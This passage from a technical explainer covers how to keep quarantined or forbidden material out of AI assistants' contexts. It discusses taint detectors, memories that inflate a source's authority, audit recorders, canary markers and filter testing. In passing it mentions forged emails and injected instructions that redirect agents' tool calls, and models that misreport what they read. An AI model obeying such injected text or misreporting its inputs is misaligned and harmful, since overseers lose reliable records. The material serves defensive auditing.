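1. It builds a graph of the tool calls and of what the assistant wrote to and read from memory. It saves source labels along with each memory, so they come back when a later session retrieves it.
2. At each sink, it looks for content from the connected sources. It first checks for a unique string that it added to the source, then for overlapping text, and then for similar meaning, which it measures with embeddings. Finally it compares the sink with small pieces of the source, because one relevant paragraph can get lost in a long page.
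3. If it finds no content, it replaces the source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found." A language model then judges whether the assistant would still have made the same call. If not, NeuroTaint reports an influence.

Cai and colleagues tested this on 400 scenarios across 20 software frameworks for building assistants. Information was meant to flow from source to sink in half of the scenarios. Precision is the share of alarms that were right, and recall is the share of real flows that the detector found. The last row of the table is a calculation for comparison.

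| Detector | Real flows found, of 200 | False alarms, of 200 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| FIDES baseline | 108 | 106 | 0.505 | 0.540 | 0.522 |
| Raising an alarm every time | 200 | 200 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.667 |

The baseline did worse than a detector that always raises an alarm, which suggests it is a poor stand-in for FIDES. It mainly looks for a known path from a source tool to a sink tool, and it raised no alarms on four of the 20 frameworks. As Costa and colleagues define FIDES, a tool call that the model makes after reading a forged email carries the untrusted label of the whole context, however the call is worded. FIDES would block more of the harmful calls than the baseline detected, but it would also block many harmless ones. NeuroTaint's advantage over FIDES is that it can often tell harmful calls from harmless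 ones.

The detector's reported precision may be somewhat inflated. Cai and colleagues required a similarity of 0.60 for an ordinary match in meaning but 0.95 under what they call "safe-control policies". If these policies apply to the harmless scenarios, as the name suggests, the detector was least sensitive in the scenarios where any alarm would have been false.

NeuroTaint missed 13 flows. In 10 of them, repeated paraphrasing or storage in memory had made the text less similar to the source. In the other 3, the source had only influenced a decision. Most false alarms came from texts on the same topic as the source or from facts the model had already learned.

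False alarms would matter more in practice because real leaks are rarer than in the benchmark, where half the cases are leaks. If 100 of 10,000 sessions contained a leak, NeuroTaint would flag about 94 of those 100 and about 790 harmless sessions at its benchmark rates, so only about one alarm in nine would be correct.

An offline detector can show an inspector a probable route from a source to an action, even one that a search for exact words would miss. It can't stop the action, and it can only examine logged events and the tools on its lists of sources and sinks. Because it looks for effects on tool calls, it can also miss quarantined text that was in the context but had no visible effect. A session without alarms may therefore still contain a leak. To use the detector for quarantine, an inspector could list the quarantined files as sources and writes to memory as sinks. An alarm would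 then point to a stored summary that may need a stricter label.

### Memory that upgrades its sources

Trust labels can disappear when software turns conversations into long-term memories. Suppose an outside document claims that a user lives in Seattle, and the assistant saves "The user lives in Seattle." The memory reads as if the user had said so. If the organisation later quarantines everything from that document, nothing in the saved sentence shows that the quarantine applies to it.

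Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, measured how often this happens. They wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories. In one history of each pair, the user states a claim directly, and in the other, the claim comes from a source that doesn't justify the later action, such as a tool or the assistant's own suggestion. They tested all 49 combinations of seven models and seven sets of instructions for writing memories.

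In 48 of the combinations, at least one memory implied more authority than its source had. The remaining combination saved none of the unauthorised claims, so the absence of this error doesn't show that it handled sources well. On average, the models saved 26.0% of the unauthorised claims and overstated the authority of 17.8%, about two-thirds of those they saved.

Instructions to the model helped but didn't solve the problem. When Zhan and colleagues made the models keep the claim, 55.8% of the unauthorised claims were upgrades. This fell to 9.9% when they also told the models to preserve who said it, how certain it was and whether the user had endorsed it.

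Storing the authority separately worked better. In a test of the whole process, a model identified the message that best supported each memory, and fixed code assigned a label according to whether that message came from the user, the assistant or a tool. With these labels, the rate of unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to 0.0%, while the completion rate for legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%. Because the label depends on one message, a memory that combines a user's statement with a forged document could still get the user's label, whereas the join rule would give it the more restrictive one.

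Knowing the source isn't enough when permissions change. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) gives an example in which a manager lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a supplier, then later restricts the buyer to lunches. An accounting record then lists the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The model that maintains the memory mistakes this description for a permission, and the assistant later places a forbidden order without any attacker being involved.

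When a model updated a structured memory step by step, the memory wrongly permitted up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests. An assistant given a memory with this error carried out the forbidden action in 99.0% of trials. When Cerruti and colleagues replaced the memory with a correct one and changed nothing else, the assistant carried out the action in one of 390 trials. Using a more careful model as the assistant would therefore help little, because the false permission would already be in its context.

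Cerruti and colleagues then tried source filtering, which keeps a permission only if every source it cites is valid and comes from someone entitled to grant it. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate actions also fell, from 93.1% to 53.2%. The filter deleted valid permissions because they also cited a colleague. It still left false permissions for 5.4% of unauthorised requests, because a memory can cite the right manager but get the scope or expiry date wrong, or omit a later withdrawal.

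Rebuilding the memory from the full history after every three blocks of messages did better. It reduced unauthorised actions from 27.7% to 4.3%, averaged over the three kinds of task, without reducing legitimate ones. The benefit depended on timing, though. In a smaller test, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild.

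An instruction to record only permissions from authorised people reduced errors in procurement and finance but nearly doubled the rate of unauthorised actions in cybersecurity, from 10.5% to 20.4%. The main problem in cybersecurity was that valid changes failed to reach the memory, because the software rejected badly formatted updates and kept the old version, including permissions that someone had since withdrawn. The instruction made such failures more common.

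A quarantine notice can get lost in the same way if a model has to read it and update the memory. It is safer for the system that records the quarantine to change the item's label directly, and for code to check that label before each model call.

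## Recording and searching what the model was sent

An exclusion rule restricts what may be in the model's context, so checking it requires the exact content sent in each model call. Ordinary logs often record other things, such as the user's question, the list of search results or the finished answer. Quarantined text can enter the context without appearing in any of these.

### Where the recorder has to sit

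The recorder has to copy the request after the last change and before it goes to the model. Suppose an application assembles a prompt and logs it. A software library then adds descriptions of the available tools, and a company gateway adds standing instructions and forwards everything to the model provider. If one of the tool descriptions names a confidential project, the log won't contain the name. Liu tests for this kind of error by changing a context after the software has sealed it.

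*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) points out that ordinary code has to write the record, because a model may misreport what it read. In their design, the code that runs between model calls records each movement of information from one place to another, in a store that the assistant can't change.

A recorder that sits too early can miss several kinds of content:

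| What it misses | Why |
|---|---|
| Retries | The library that contacts the provider repeats a failed call by itself |
| Calls to a backup model | The gateway switches models after the application has logged the request |
| Calls by sub-agents | Each sub-agent has its own context, separate from the main conversation |
| Calls to embedding and reranking models | The search service makes them, often in a different program |
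| Attachments | The log holds the file's name, and the software adds the contents later |
| Tool descriptions | The software adds them from a separate list when it sends the request |

Retries alone can leave a noticeable gap in a log that has one entry per answer. Liu's main experiment made 30,524 attempts at 30,000 planned answers, so such a log would have missed 524 calls.

Sub-agents need their own records because they can read things that the main model never mentions. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models build AI agents for businesses. In its software, the main model delegates coding to a sub-agent through two text fields, and each delegation starts a new conversation. But files from earlier work stay in the shared workspace, so the sub-agent can open a file that the main model didn't mention in either field.

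It is hard to prove that a log is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder*, a 2026 design by Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, protects a log of an assistant's tool calls against tampering, but explicitly doesn't guarantee that every event reaches the log. An organisation can partly address this by giving the provider's access key only to the recording program, so software that bypasses the recorder can't call the model. It can also compare the recorded call and token counts with the provider's bill. Srivastava and colleagues found that the costs in their run metadata did not consistently cover all model calls.

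Even a perfect copy of the request can differ from what the model read. Some providers store earlier turns or uploaded files and let an application refer to them by an identifier. The auditor then needs the stored text too. Cached computation can also outlast the text it came from. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which an assistant abandoned part of a session but the server kept its cache of that part. The leftover cache changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the request didn't contain the abandoned text. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect this problem mainly on servers that keep a session's cache between turns. They recommend recording the server's session and cache identifiers, or noting that the provider doesn't reveal them.

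### A record that an auditor can replay

Consider again the assistant that holds f₁, a launch date from a group chat with Alice and Bob, and s, a summary made from f₁ and a price list, f₃. The owner and Bob ask a question. The first attempt goes out at 10:00:02 and times out. At 10:00:05 someone quarantines the price list, and at 10:00:09 the software tries again with a backup model. The record of the retry might look like this:

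| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Call identifier | Call 204, attempt 2 | Separates the retry from the first attempt |
| Model | Backup model B | Shows whether the rule permits this model |
| Viewers | Owner, Bob | Needed for the audience test |
| Items and versions | Instructions v12; f₁ v1; s v2; question v1 | Lists everything in the context |
| Label snapshot | Number 18, taken at 10:00:08 | Gives the audiences, grants and quarantine states |
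| Policy version | 5 | Identifies the rule in force at the time |
| Hash of the final text | 9c41…e07b | Ties the record to the exact text |
| Hash of the previous record | 52fa…11d8 | Reveals changes to the log |

A hash is a short code computed from a text, and even a small change to the text produces a different one. The auditor replays the rule as follows:

1. Compute the hash of the stored text and compare it with the record. If they differ, the stored text is not what the software sent.
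2. Match every part of the text to a listed item. A paragraph that belongs to no item arrived by an unrecorded path, and a rule that fails closed treats it as a violation.
3. Load snapshot 18 and policy version 5, and test each item. f₁ passes because it is current and its audience includes both viewers. s fails because one of its sources, f₃, is in quarantine.
4. Do the same for the first attempt with its own snapshot. Both items pass.

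The first call complied with the rule, but the retry broke it, probably because the software reused the old context. A log with one entry per question would not have shown the violation.

If snapshot 18 didn't include the new quarantine, s would pass the replay. The auditor should therefore compare snapshots with the log of the system where people quarantine items, which in this case shows the quarantine at 10:00:05.

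With every memory the assistant writes, Liu stores the policy version and the software's confidence about who was present, so an auditor can trace a wrong audience back to weak evidence. For search results, Zhang and colleagues recommend logging each passage's document identifier, its rank and a hash of its text. The hash shows whether someone changed the passage after the company reviewed it.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to detect tampering with the log. Each entry contains a hash of its own content combined with the hash of the previous entry. A small program recomputes the chain and reports the first mismatch. If someone deletes the most recent entries, the remaining chain still matches, so the organisation should regularly copy the latest hash to a separate system. The chain also can't reveal a call that nobody recorded.

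Separate fields are much easier to search than free text. Bindschaedler and colleagues searched artificial logs of assistants' actions for particular events. Queries on named fields returned only relevant events. With text search, only 1.3% of results were relevant for events involving a safety check, and 7.7% for delegated tasks.

Such records are small and quick to write. In Shah and Kathrotia's test, writing a record of one context assembly took a median of 12.5 microseconds, and the records averaged 499 bytes. Storing the full text takes far more space, especially if an assistant resends a long conversation with each call. Software can save space by storing each piece of text once and recording the order of the pieces. It can then use the final hash to confirm that it can rebuild the context exactly.

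### Six ways to search the text

An auditor has to search the text for quarantined content as well as the item lists for identifiers, because summaries, pasted passages and tool output can lose their identifiers. The table compares how six methods work. "Normalising" means putting text into a standard form, for example by removing line breaks and invisible characters.

| Method | Copying | Reformatting | Truncation | Translation | Paraphrase | Typical false alarms |
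|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item identifiers | If software records the link | Same | Same | Same | Same | Items whose quarantined part is no longer there |
| Planted random marker | Yes | Usually, after normalising | If the marker is in the part kept | Usually | Sometimes | Lists of markers and test reports |
| Exact strings from the document | Yes | After normalising | If the string is in the part kept | Names and numbers only | Names and numbers only | Stock phrases, quotations in permitted files |
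| Overlapping-word fingerprints | Yes | After normalising | If enough text remains | No | Light edits only | Templates and legal boilerplate |
| Semantic similarity | Yes | Yes | If the subject is still clear | With a multilingual embedding model | Often | Permitted texts on the same subject |
| A model as judge | Yes | Yes | If the key fact remains | Usually | Usually | The same fact from a permitted source |

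**Fingerprints.** To fingerprint a document, software stores a hash of every run of, say, five consecutive words. It then counts how many of those runs appear in the context. A passage of 100 words has 96 runs. If someone replaces every tenth word, 50 runs survive, which is still strong evidence of copying. If someone replaces every fifth word, none survive, because each run contains a changed word. Shorter runs tolerate more editing but match more unrelated text.

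Methods that compare meaning can detect leaked text that has been transformed in more ways, but they can confuse a leak with a permitted text on the same subject, as NeuroTaint sometimes did. A judge model also has to read the suspect text, often next to the quarantined original, so the search itself can break the quarantine rule if that rule covers every model call.

Shah and Kathrotia compared exact checks with checks of meaning in 120 deliberately faulty runs. Checks that didn't use a model, such as comparing identifiers and hashes, detected 110 of the faults. The ones they missed were summaries whose rewording lost a user's instruction but kept every identifier. The full set of checks detected 118, and a log of tool calls alone detected 20. The faults included injected instructions and reused approvals, so these are not detection rates for quarantined text. Shah and Kathrotia also designed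 their records to expose these kinds of fault.

### Choosing and finding markers

A marker can be a random string, an invented fact or an unlikely sequence of words. *ContextLeak* (2025), which tests how much private text models reveal from their contexts, uses all three: 64 random hexadecimal digits, false statements such as "The sun rises in the west", and strings of 16 rare tokens. A random string of that length almost never occurs by accident. An invented fact is more likely to survive translation or summarizing, but the auditor has to search by meaning to find it. The fact should also be more specific than a claim about the sun. It could state, for example, that a warehouse in a made-up town closes at 16:40. Invented facts belong in decoy documents, because a colleague who is allowed to read a real file might believe them.

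Markers can also be invisible. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to hide an identifier in a document's text so that a filter at the AI provider can detect it before the model reads the document. The first uses invisible or look-alike characters in an existing document. The second uses a small language model to write a decoy document whose word choices encode the identifier, and adds hidden characters that don't interfere with the encoding. With both methods, the filter recovered every identifier after ordinary handling and routine clean-up. After deliberate attempts to remove the identifiers, the filter still recovered 97% of them from the decoys, but a bad combination of the techniques reduced this to 0%. There were no false positives, because the filter verifies each identifier cryptographically.

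Markers are less likely to survive rewriting. In *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026), 91% of markers survived at a paraphrasing level of 10%, 62% at 50%, and 31% at 100%. The paper's method is meant to detect whether a model was trained on marked text, so its detection rates don't apply to searching a context. Its markers also include code patterns and sentence structures, which may survive at different rates from a random string.

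A search can miss an intact marker if it runs on the wrong form of the text. Zhang and colleagues warn that invisible characters between letters defeat string matching, and they recommend comparing the raw text with a normalised version. But normalising can destroy a marker made of invisible characters, so the software should search the raw text for hidden markers and the normalised text for visible ones. It should also decode attachments before searching them. In AppSci-Bench, attachments arrive in base64, which represents a file's bytes as letters, digits and a few symbols, so a search of the raw request wouldn't find a phrase in the file.

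Testers should check the search tool by putting a marker into a harmless test context and confirming that the search raises an alarm. According to *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025), the default marker checks in two security tools, Vigil and Rebuff, detected none of the prompt leaks in the paper's experiments. Those tools search the model's answers instead of its context, but a search of the context can also miss leaks without any visible error.

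### One marker through a chunk boundary and a summary

Suppose the quarantined price list contains the marker K7Q2-M9XT-4WRB, followed by "Unit price from 1 March: €37.50". The marker starts at character 993 of the file. The software cuts the file into chunks of 1,000 characters without overlap, so one chunk ends with "K7Q2-M9X" and the next begins with "T-4WRB". The second chunk, which contains the price, enters the context, but a search for the marker finds nothing.

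A chunk boundary would split a randomly placed marker in about 13 of 1,000 cases. Overlapping the chunks by at least 13 characters ensures that one of the two chunks contains the whole marker. A more common problem is that a long file has many chunks and only one or two contain the marker. To get at least one whole marker into every full chunk of 1,000 characters, the tester has to start a new marker at least once every 987 characters.

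Now suppose a model summarises the price list, other models work from the result, and the marker disappears in the first summary.

| Text in the context | Marker | Search for "37.50" | Five-word runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk with the whole marker and the price | Found | Found | Found |
| Chunk with half the marker and the price | Missed | Found | Found |
| "From March the supplier will charge €37.50 each." | Missed | Found | Missed |
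| "The price rises to just under forty euros in spring." | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| "Set aside €75,000 for the launch order." | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Semantic similarity might flag the sentence about forty euros, but it might also flag a genuine email about the supplier's prices. It is unlikely to flag the budget, which mentions neither the supplier nor a unit price. A judge model could connect the budget to the price list only if it were given the order size of 2,000 units. Lineage would find all five texts if the software had recorded every link.

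A search that finds nothing is therefore good evidence against verbatim copies that include a marker, weaker evidence against other copies, and almost no evidence against summaries and conclusions.

### Reading the 348 hits in AppSci-Bench

Searches broad enough to catch more than a random marker produce hits that someone has to read. One example is AppSci-Bench, whose seven tasks include reviewing invoices and answering bank customers' questions. A model builds an agent and must not see the cases that will test the agent, so those cases are quarantined data during the building phase.

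Srivastava and colleagues require every task to pass a leakage check before any scored run. A program searches a snapshot of the files, the records of model calls and the event log, which together contain everything the building model could see during a run. It looks for three classes of marker, covering privileged files, pointers to the evaluation and leaks into the context. The researchers deliberately set the program to raise too many alarms, and a person then reads each match with its surrounding text to decide whether it is a leak.

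The program reported 348 hits across the seven tasks, and the human reading found no real leaks. One cause of the false hits was the phrase "ground truth", which can refer to the correct answers in the hidden evaluation, but which the models also used for test cases they had invented during the build.

The number of hits is therefore a poor measure of the number of leaks. Blocking every run with a hit would have stopped work over a common phrase, but ignoring the alarms because most were false would have missed a real leak among them. Whether a hit is serious depends on where the matched text came from. The phrase "ground truth" is harmless in a file that the model wrote, but would be serious next to an answer from the hidden set. The reviewer needs the surrounding text, the item's identifier and the call in which the match appeared.

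The clean result also depends on the reader. At one minute per hit, 348 hits take almost six hours, and someone who has dismissed 300 in a row may not read the next one carefully. Srivastava and colleagues don't mention testing the check with planted leaks, so the result doesn't show how many real leaks the program or the reader would have caught. An organisation can measure this by hiding a few artificial leaks among the hits. It should also record the reason for each dismissal so that a second person can check a sample.

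Alarms from precise markers can be used to stop a run automatically. AppSci-Bench does this with the task description it gives the building model. Its software removes the private fields, scans the result for structural markers and stops the run if any remain. A broad phrase search is better suited to a review before release, because a person can read several hundred hits once but not after every request.

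### The record as another copy

A recorder that stores full contexts also stores any quarantined text that got into them. It also keeps confidential material the model was allowed to read, perhaps for longer than the original system does. If an employee can search the logs through an assistant, the search can bring the stored text back into a model's context.

A log file's name can leak quarantined information. In AppSci-Bench, the building model interviews a customer simulated by another model. Srivastava and colleagues give the building model access to its log files one by one, because the full folder includes a file whose name would reveal the simulation.

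An organisation can store the full text, only hashes, or only identifiers:

| What the record stores | What an auditor can check | What a thief learns |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | The rule, unlisted text, and any of the six searches | Everything the model read |
| Hashes of the items and the final text | Whether an exact text was sent | Short or predictable texts, by guessing |
| Item identifiers and versions | The rule, for items that software listed correctly | Which files exist and who used them |

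Hashes of individual items can reveal an exact copy that lost its identifier, but they no longer match if the copy has even one added space. They can also expose private text. If Alice wrote "My door code is 74200", someone who steals the hash and guesses the wording can hash all 100,000 five-digit versions in about a second and see which one matches. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for identifiers, since nobody can test guesses without the secret key. For text that people may need to review, they recommend storage with encryption or restricted access.

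Companies often need to know which calls included a particular document, and identifiers are enough to answer that. If a company discovers in October that a manual is poisoned, it can list the September calls that included the manual. It can't use identifiers to find a call in which an employee pasted a paragraph from the manual, because the pasted text had no identifier.

Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid some of these problems by keeping hashes and basic details in the log and storing the full content separately in encrypted form. Each event has its own key, so an auditor who investigates three events out of a thousand can receive three keys and read nothing else. But anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch can read every event in it. Their recorder doesn't cover the text of model calls, but the same arrangement could store it.

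To erase one context in this design, the organisation has to delete the encrypted text and its backups. Destroying the event's key isn't enough, because the software can recompute it from the master secret for as long as that secret exists.

The organisation could, for example, keep full text for a few weeks and only identifiers and keyed hashes after that. This limits the damage from a stolen log, but nobody can then search the old contexts for a newly quarantined passage. Shah and Kathrotia add that the part of a conversation that led to a memory must stay available as long as the memory exists, or an auditor can't trace the memory.

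## Testing the rule before release and after each change

Records of real contexts reveal only leaks that have already happened. A tester can find faults earlier by building a small artificial store, deciding in advance which items each request may use, and inspecting the contexts that the software assembles. Most of these tests don't need a model call, because the software can assemble a context without sending it.

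The examples again use f₁, a launch date with the audience {owner, Alice, Bob}, and f₂, a private remark with the audience {owner, Alice}.

### Comparing two implementations

A production filter is often complicated because it has to be fast. The tester can check it against a short, slow program that evaluates the admission condition for each item directly from its labels. The tester runs both programs on the same randomly generated people, items, grants and quarantine states, and investigates every disagreement. For example, if the production filter admits f₁ and f₂ when Bob is talking to the assistant, but the simple program admits only f₁, the production filter has a fault.

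*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes the use of this method in developing Cedar, an open-source language for access rules. Cedar's developers wrote a short model of the language in Lean, which can also check mathematical proofs, and compared it with the production code on millions of random inputs. The developers found 10 bugs through these comparisons and 11 more through random tests of other properties. In one case, the two programs gave different lengths for the same text because they counted different units, such as bytes and characters.

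Random test cases are useful only if they reach the difficult parts of the code. If each item is visible to two of the owner's 100 contacts, a randomly chosen contact is allowed to see it only 2% of the time. A filter that wrongly excluded everything would agree with the correct program in 98% of cases. The tester should therefore choose groups of viewers close to the item's audience, such as the exact audience, the audience minus one person, and the audience plus one person. Disselkoen and colleagues had a similar problem. In a typical run, 35.5% of the conditions in one set of random rules were simply "true" or "false". A new generator reduced this to 9.7%.

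They also list nine bugs that their random tests missed. Three appeared only with inputs that the generator didn't produce or was very unlikely to produce, three involved malformed inputs, and three were in functions that the tests never called. One of the nine was in the operation that checks membership, such as whether a user belongs to a group, which is similar to the audience check in an exclusion rule.

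Comparing two programs can't reveal a mistake they share. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested 48 programs that AI coding agents had written from one specification. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. If an exclusion rule doesn't state whether people copied on an email count as viewers, both programs may leave them out and agree on the wrong answer. For some test cases, a person therefore needs to work out the correct answer from the rule's purpose.

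### Breaking the filter on purpose

Mutation testing checks whether the tests can detect a faulty filter. The tester introduces one fault into a copy of the software and runs the tests again. At least one test should fail.

Suppose the altered filter checks whether the item's audience is contained in the set of viewers, instead of the reverse. A test that looks for f₂ in a conversation with Bob still passes, because {owner, Alice} isn't contained in {owner, Bob} either. But when Alice and Bob are both present, the filter wrongly admits f₂.

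The table gives six of the faults that Liu planted, with a case that would reveal each.

| Fault | Revealing case | Faulty result |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the audience check | f₂, with Alice and Bob present | Admits f₂ |
| Leave out one viewer | f₂, with Alice and Bob present | Admits f₂ if Bob is the one left out |
| Treat unknown viewers as the owner alone | f₂, with the viewers not established | Admits f₂ |
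| Skip the check when fetching by identifier | f₂ by its identifier, with Bob present | Admits f₂ |
| Give a merged note everyone from both audiences | A digest of Alice's and Bob's private notes, with Bob present | Admits the digest |
| Reject a valid grant | An item the owner has shared with Bob, with Bob present | Excludes the item |

The last fault causes no leak, so a tester who looks only for forbidden items will miss it. The tester also has to check that permitted items reach the model's context.

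Some faults have an effect only in a carefully built store. Liu also planted one of these, checking permissions after ranking. A test for it needs enough forbidden matches to crowd the permitted ones out of the results.

*Text2NGAC* (2026) shows that this kind of testing can find real gaps. It describes software in which language models extract access rules from text and a checker verifies them. The developers planted eight kinds of fault, with 30 altered versions of each kind for every dataset. The checker missed every fault of one kind because of a gap the developers had shipped without noticing. After they fixed the gap, the checker caught all of them.

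### Transforming data and checking that access never widens

With a large store of real documents, a tester may not know exactly which items belong in a context, but she can still know how the result should change when the data changes. Metamorphic testing uses such relations. *MeTMaP* (2024) describes it as transforming an existing test case by a fixed rule and checking that the old and new outputs are related as expected.

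For quarantine, the main relation is that a transformation must not give anyone new access:

| Transformation | What must hold afterwards |
|---|---|
| Summarise several items | Only groups that may see every source may see the summary |
| Merge two notes | Only groups that may see both notes may see the result |
| Move or copy a quarantined file | The file and the copy stay out of every context |
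| Relabel an item as quarantined | The item and everything made from it are absent from the next call |
| Remove a person from an audience | No group gains access |
| Restore a backup | Items quarantined since the backup stay out |

An explicit grant is the exception, since its purpose is to widen access.

Suppose the assistant merges a note for {owner, Alice, Bob} with a note for {owner, Bob, Carol}. The merged note's audience should be {owner, Bob}. With three contacts, there are eight possible groups that include the owner, and only the owner alone and the owner with Bob should be allowed to see the merged note. If the software wrongly combines the audiences into {owner, Alice, Bob, Carol}, it will let all eight groups see it. A tester who tried only the two permitted groups would find no error, so she should test all eight.

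*When Knowledge Changes* (2026) applies metamorphic testing to RAG systems whose documents change, using 11 kinds of transformation to the index or the context. Only 12% to 45% of the faults found by either the index tests or the context tests were found by both. The study looked for errors in general, not leaks, but the low overlap is a reason to apply transformations to both the index and the context.

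These relations limit access but never require it, so a system that returns nothing satisfies all of them. Each transformation test therefore needs a second test that passes only if a permitted item appears.

### Running the same request with and without the item

Running a search with and without the quarantined items, as described earlier, shows whether they take up candidate slots. The tester can extend this comparison to the whole context by creating two stores that differ in only one item, sending the same request to both and comparing the resulting contexts. If she changes the item's content instead of deleting it, she can also see whether information from the item reaches the context.

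This can reveal leaks that a text search would miss. Suppose the price list gives €37.50 per unit in one store and €52 in the other. The tester lets the assistant write summaries and facts as usual, quarantines the price list in both stores, and asks about the budget for 2,000 units. If one context contains "Set aside €75,000" and the other "Set aside €104,000", the quarantined price has influenced both. Searching for the unit price would find nothing in either context, but comparing them reveals the leak without the tester having to guess which words to look for.

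In *Testing Noninterference, Quickly* (2014), Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues used paired runs to test simulated computers that label numbers as public or secret. They generated pairs of random programs that differed only in their secret numbers, then compared the public results. In one failing pair, the programs wrote the public number 1 to memory location 0 or 1 depending on a secret, so the number's position revealed the secret. A quarantined document can leak in the same way by changing the order of permitted passages.

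Hriţcu and colleagues tested their method on more than 45 bugs, including ones they had planted, and quickly found a simple failing example for each. They also found that checking a condition at each step can be much more effective than comparing only the final results. In an assistant, this means comparing the candidate lists and stored memories as well as the contexts. A difference among the lower-ranked candidates may not affect the current request but could affect the next one.

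Two contexts can also differ for harmless reasons, such as a timestamp or a model that words its summary differently each time. The tester can measure these differences by running the request on two identical stores. If those contexts differ too, she should remove the randomness where possible, or run both versions many times and compare how often a particular figure appears.

### Liu's experiment with 10,000 histories

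Liu's main experiment used 10,000 artificial conversation histories, 1,250 for each of eight themes, such as family travel and housing inspections. For each history, a program first determined who took part, who heard each fact and which evidence answered each question. It then wrote the conversations from fixed templates, without a model. Some questions came with up to eight distractors, which were similar facts about other people. For others, the only evidence was forbidden, so the correct response was to decline to answer.

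Liu built two stores that follow the admission rule, one with a flat list of items and one with a graph of relationships, and compared them with four other methods. Recall in the table is the share of relevant permitted evidence that appeared in the top five results when eight distractors were present.

| Method | Contexts with a forbidden item | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 82,266 of 100,000 | 0.674 |
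| Separate memory for each session | 0 of 60,000 | 0.740 |
| Filter after ranking | 0 of 60,000 | 0.972 |
| List of permitted items for each person | 0 of 60,000 | 0.972 |
| Liu's flat store | 0 of 100,000 | 0.972 |
| Liu's graph store | 0 of 100,000 | 0.972 |

The zeros for Liu's stores are true by construction, as Liu acknowledges. The rule excludes every forbidden item, so one could appear only if the software misapplied the rule. The experiment is evidence that the software applied it correctly on these histories. It doesn't test the rule's assumptions, because the program that generated the histories also supplied the correct participants and audiences.

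The unfiltered method's results show that the histories contained forbidden items that a search would retrieve, and that the scoring program could detect them. Without this comparison, the zeros would be much weaker evidence. Liu also tested all six methods on 2,549 questions from three outside collections of conversations, and even the unfiltered search exposed no forbidden items. Those collections contained no competing facts meant for other audiences, so a clean result on them is not evidence that a filter works.

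Three simpler methods also had no exposures, so the comparison with unfiltered search doesn't show that Liu's design is safer than other filters. Two of the three had exactly the same recall as Liu's design.

Both of Liu's stores passed the recall test against all four alternatives, which eases the common worry that a strict filter will also lose useful evidence. Liu had decided in advance to accept an average loss of at most 0.05, equivalent to one complete miss in 20 questions. The stores did better than unfiltered search because forbidden facts didn't compete with the permitted ones. On one type of question, recall for unfiltered search fell from 0.974 without distractors to 0.616 with eight, while recall for Liu's stores stayed at 0.974. The size of this advantage depends on how many distractors Liu added.

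This part of the experiment was also a paired-context test. In all 10,000 histories, both stores fetched the same 20 candidates and assembled the same context with zero, one, two, four or eight distractors. The test couldn't detect effects on ranking, though, because each history had one search index, whose word counts probably didn't change with the number of distractors.

Liu didn't confirm the hypothesis that the filter reduces answers that substitute a fact about the wrong person. Seven of 9,984 answers had this error without a filter, and none of nearly 10,000 did for each of Liu's stores. The planned statistical test subtracted at least 0.0017 from the observed difference of about 0.0007, so it couldn't have confirmed a reduction this small. A simpler test gave a p-value of 0.0078, but Liu added it afterwards, so it counts only as a hint. Because the plan required several hypotheses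 to all hold, Liu reports the joint result as not established.

The substitution counts also rely heavily on AI judges, which classified the answers that didn't exactly match an expected value, about half of the roughly 30,000. Liu had dropped an earlier requirement for a human reliability check, except for ten answers that a study author judged before the main experiment. An approved audit, in which AI judges would have reassessed a sample, never took place. The exposure and recall figures don't depend on these judges, because code calculated them from the stored contexts.

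AI coding assistants also helped write the two stores and their tests. The stores use different databases and search code but share the code that applies the admission rule, so comparing them can't reveal a mistake in that shared code.

Liu separately reports 94 successful comparison cases, 71 deliberate faults caught and 24 successful transformation cases. Liu doesn't report how many faults were planted, so the detection rate can't be calculated. The comparison cases are also few enough that a bug affecting 3% of random cases would have about a 6% chance of going undetected in all 94. All three sets of results came from an earlier version of the software. Liu ran 30 selected checks on the version used in the experiment, and all passed.

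### How many tests a rare leak requires

Suppose one user query in 2,000 causes a leak, and a tester samples user queries independently at random. The chance that she sees no leaks in 500 tests is (1 − 1/2,000)⁵⁰⁰, or about 78%. She needs about 6,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

| True leak rate | Chance that 500 tests find nothing | Tests needed for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
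| 1 in 100 | 0.7% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 78% | 5,990 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 |

The same calculation gives an upper limit on the leak rate after a clean run. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent tests find nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. This is the 95% upper bound, meaning that if the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of such runs would be clean.

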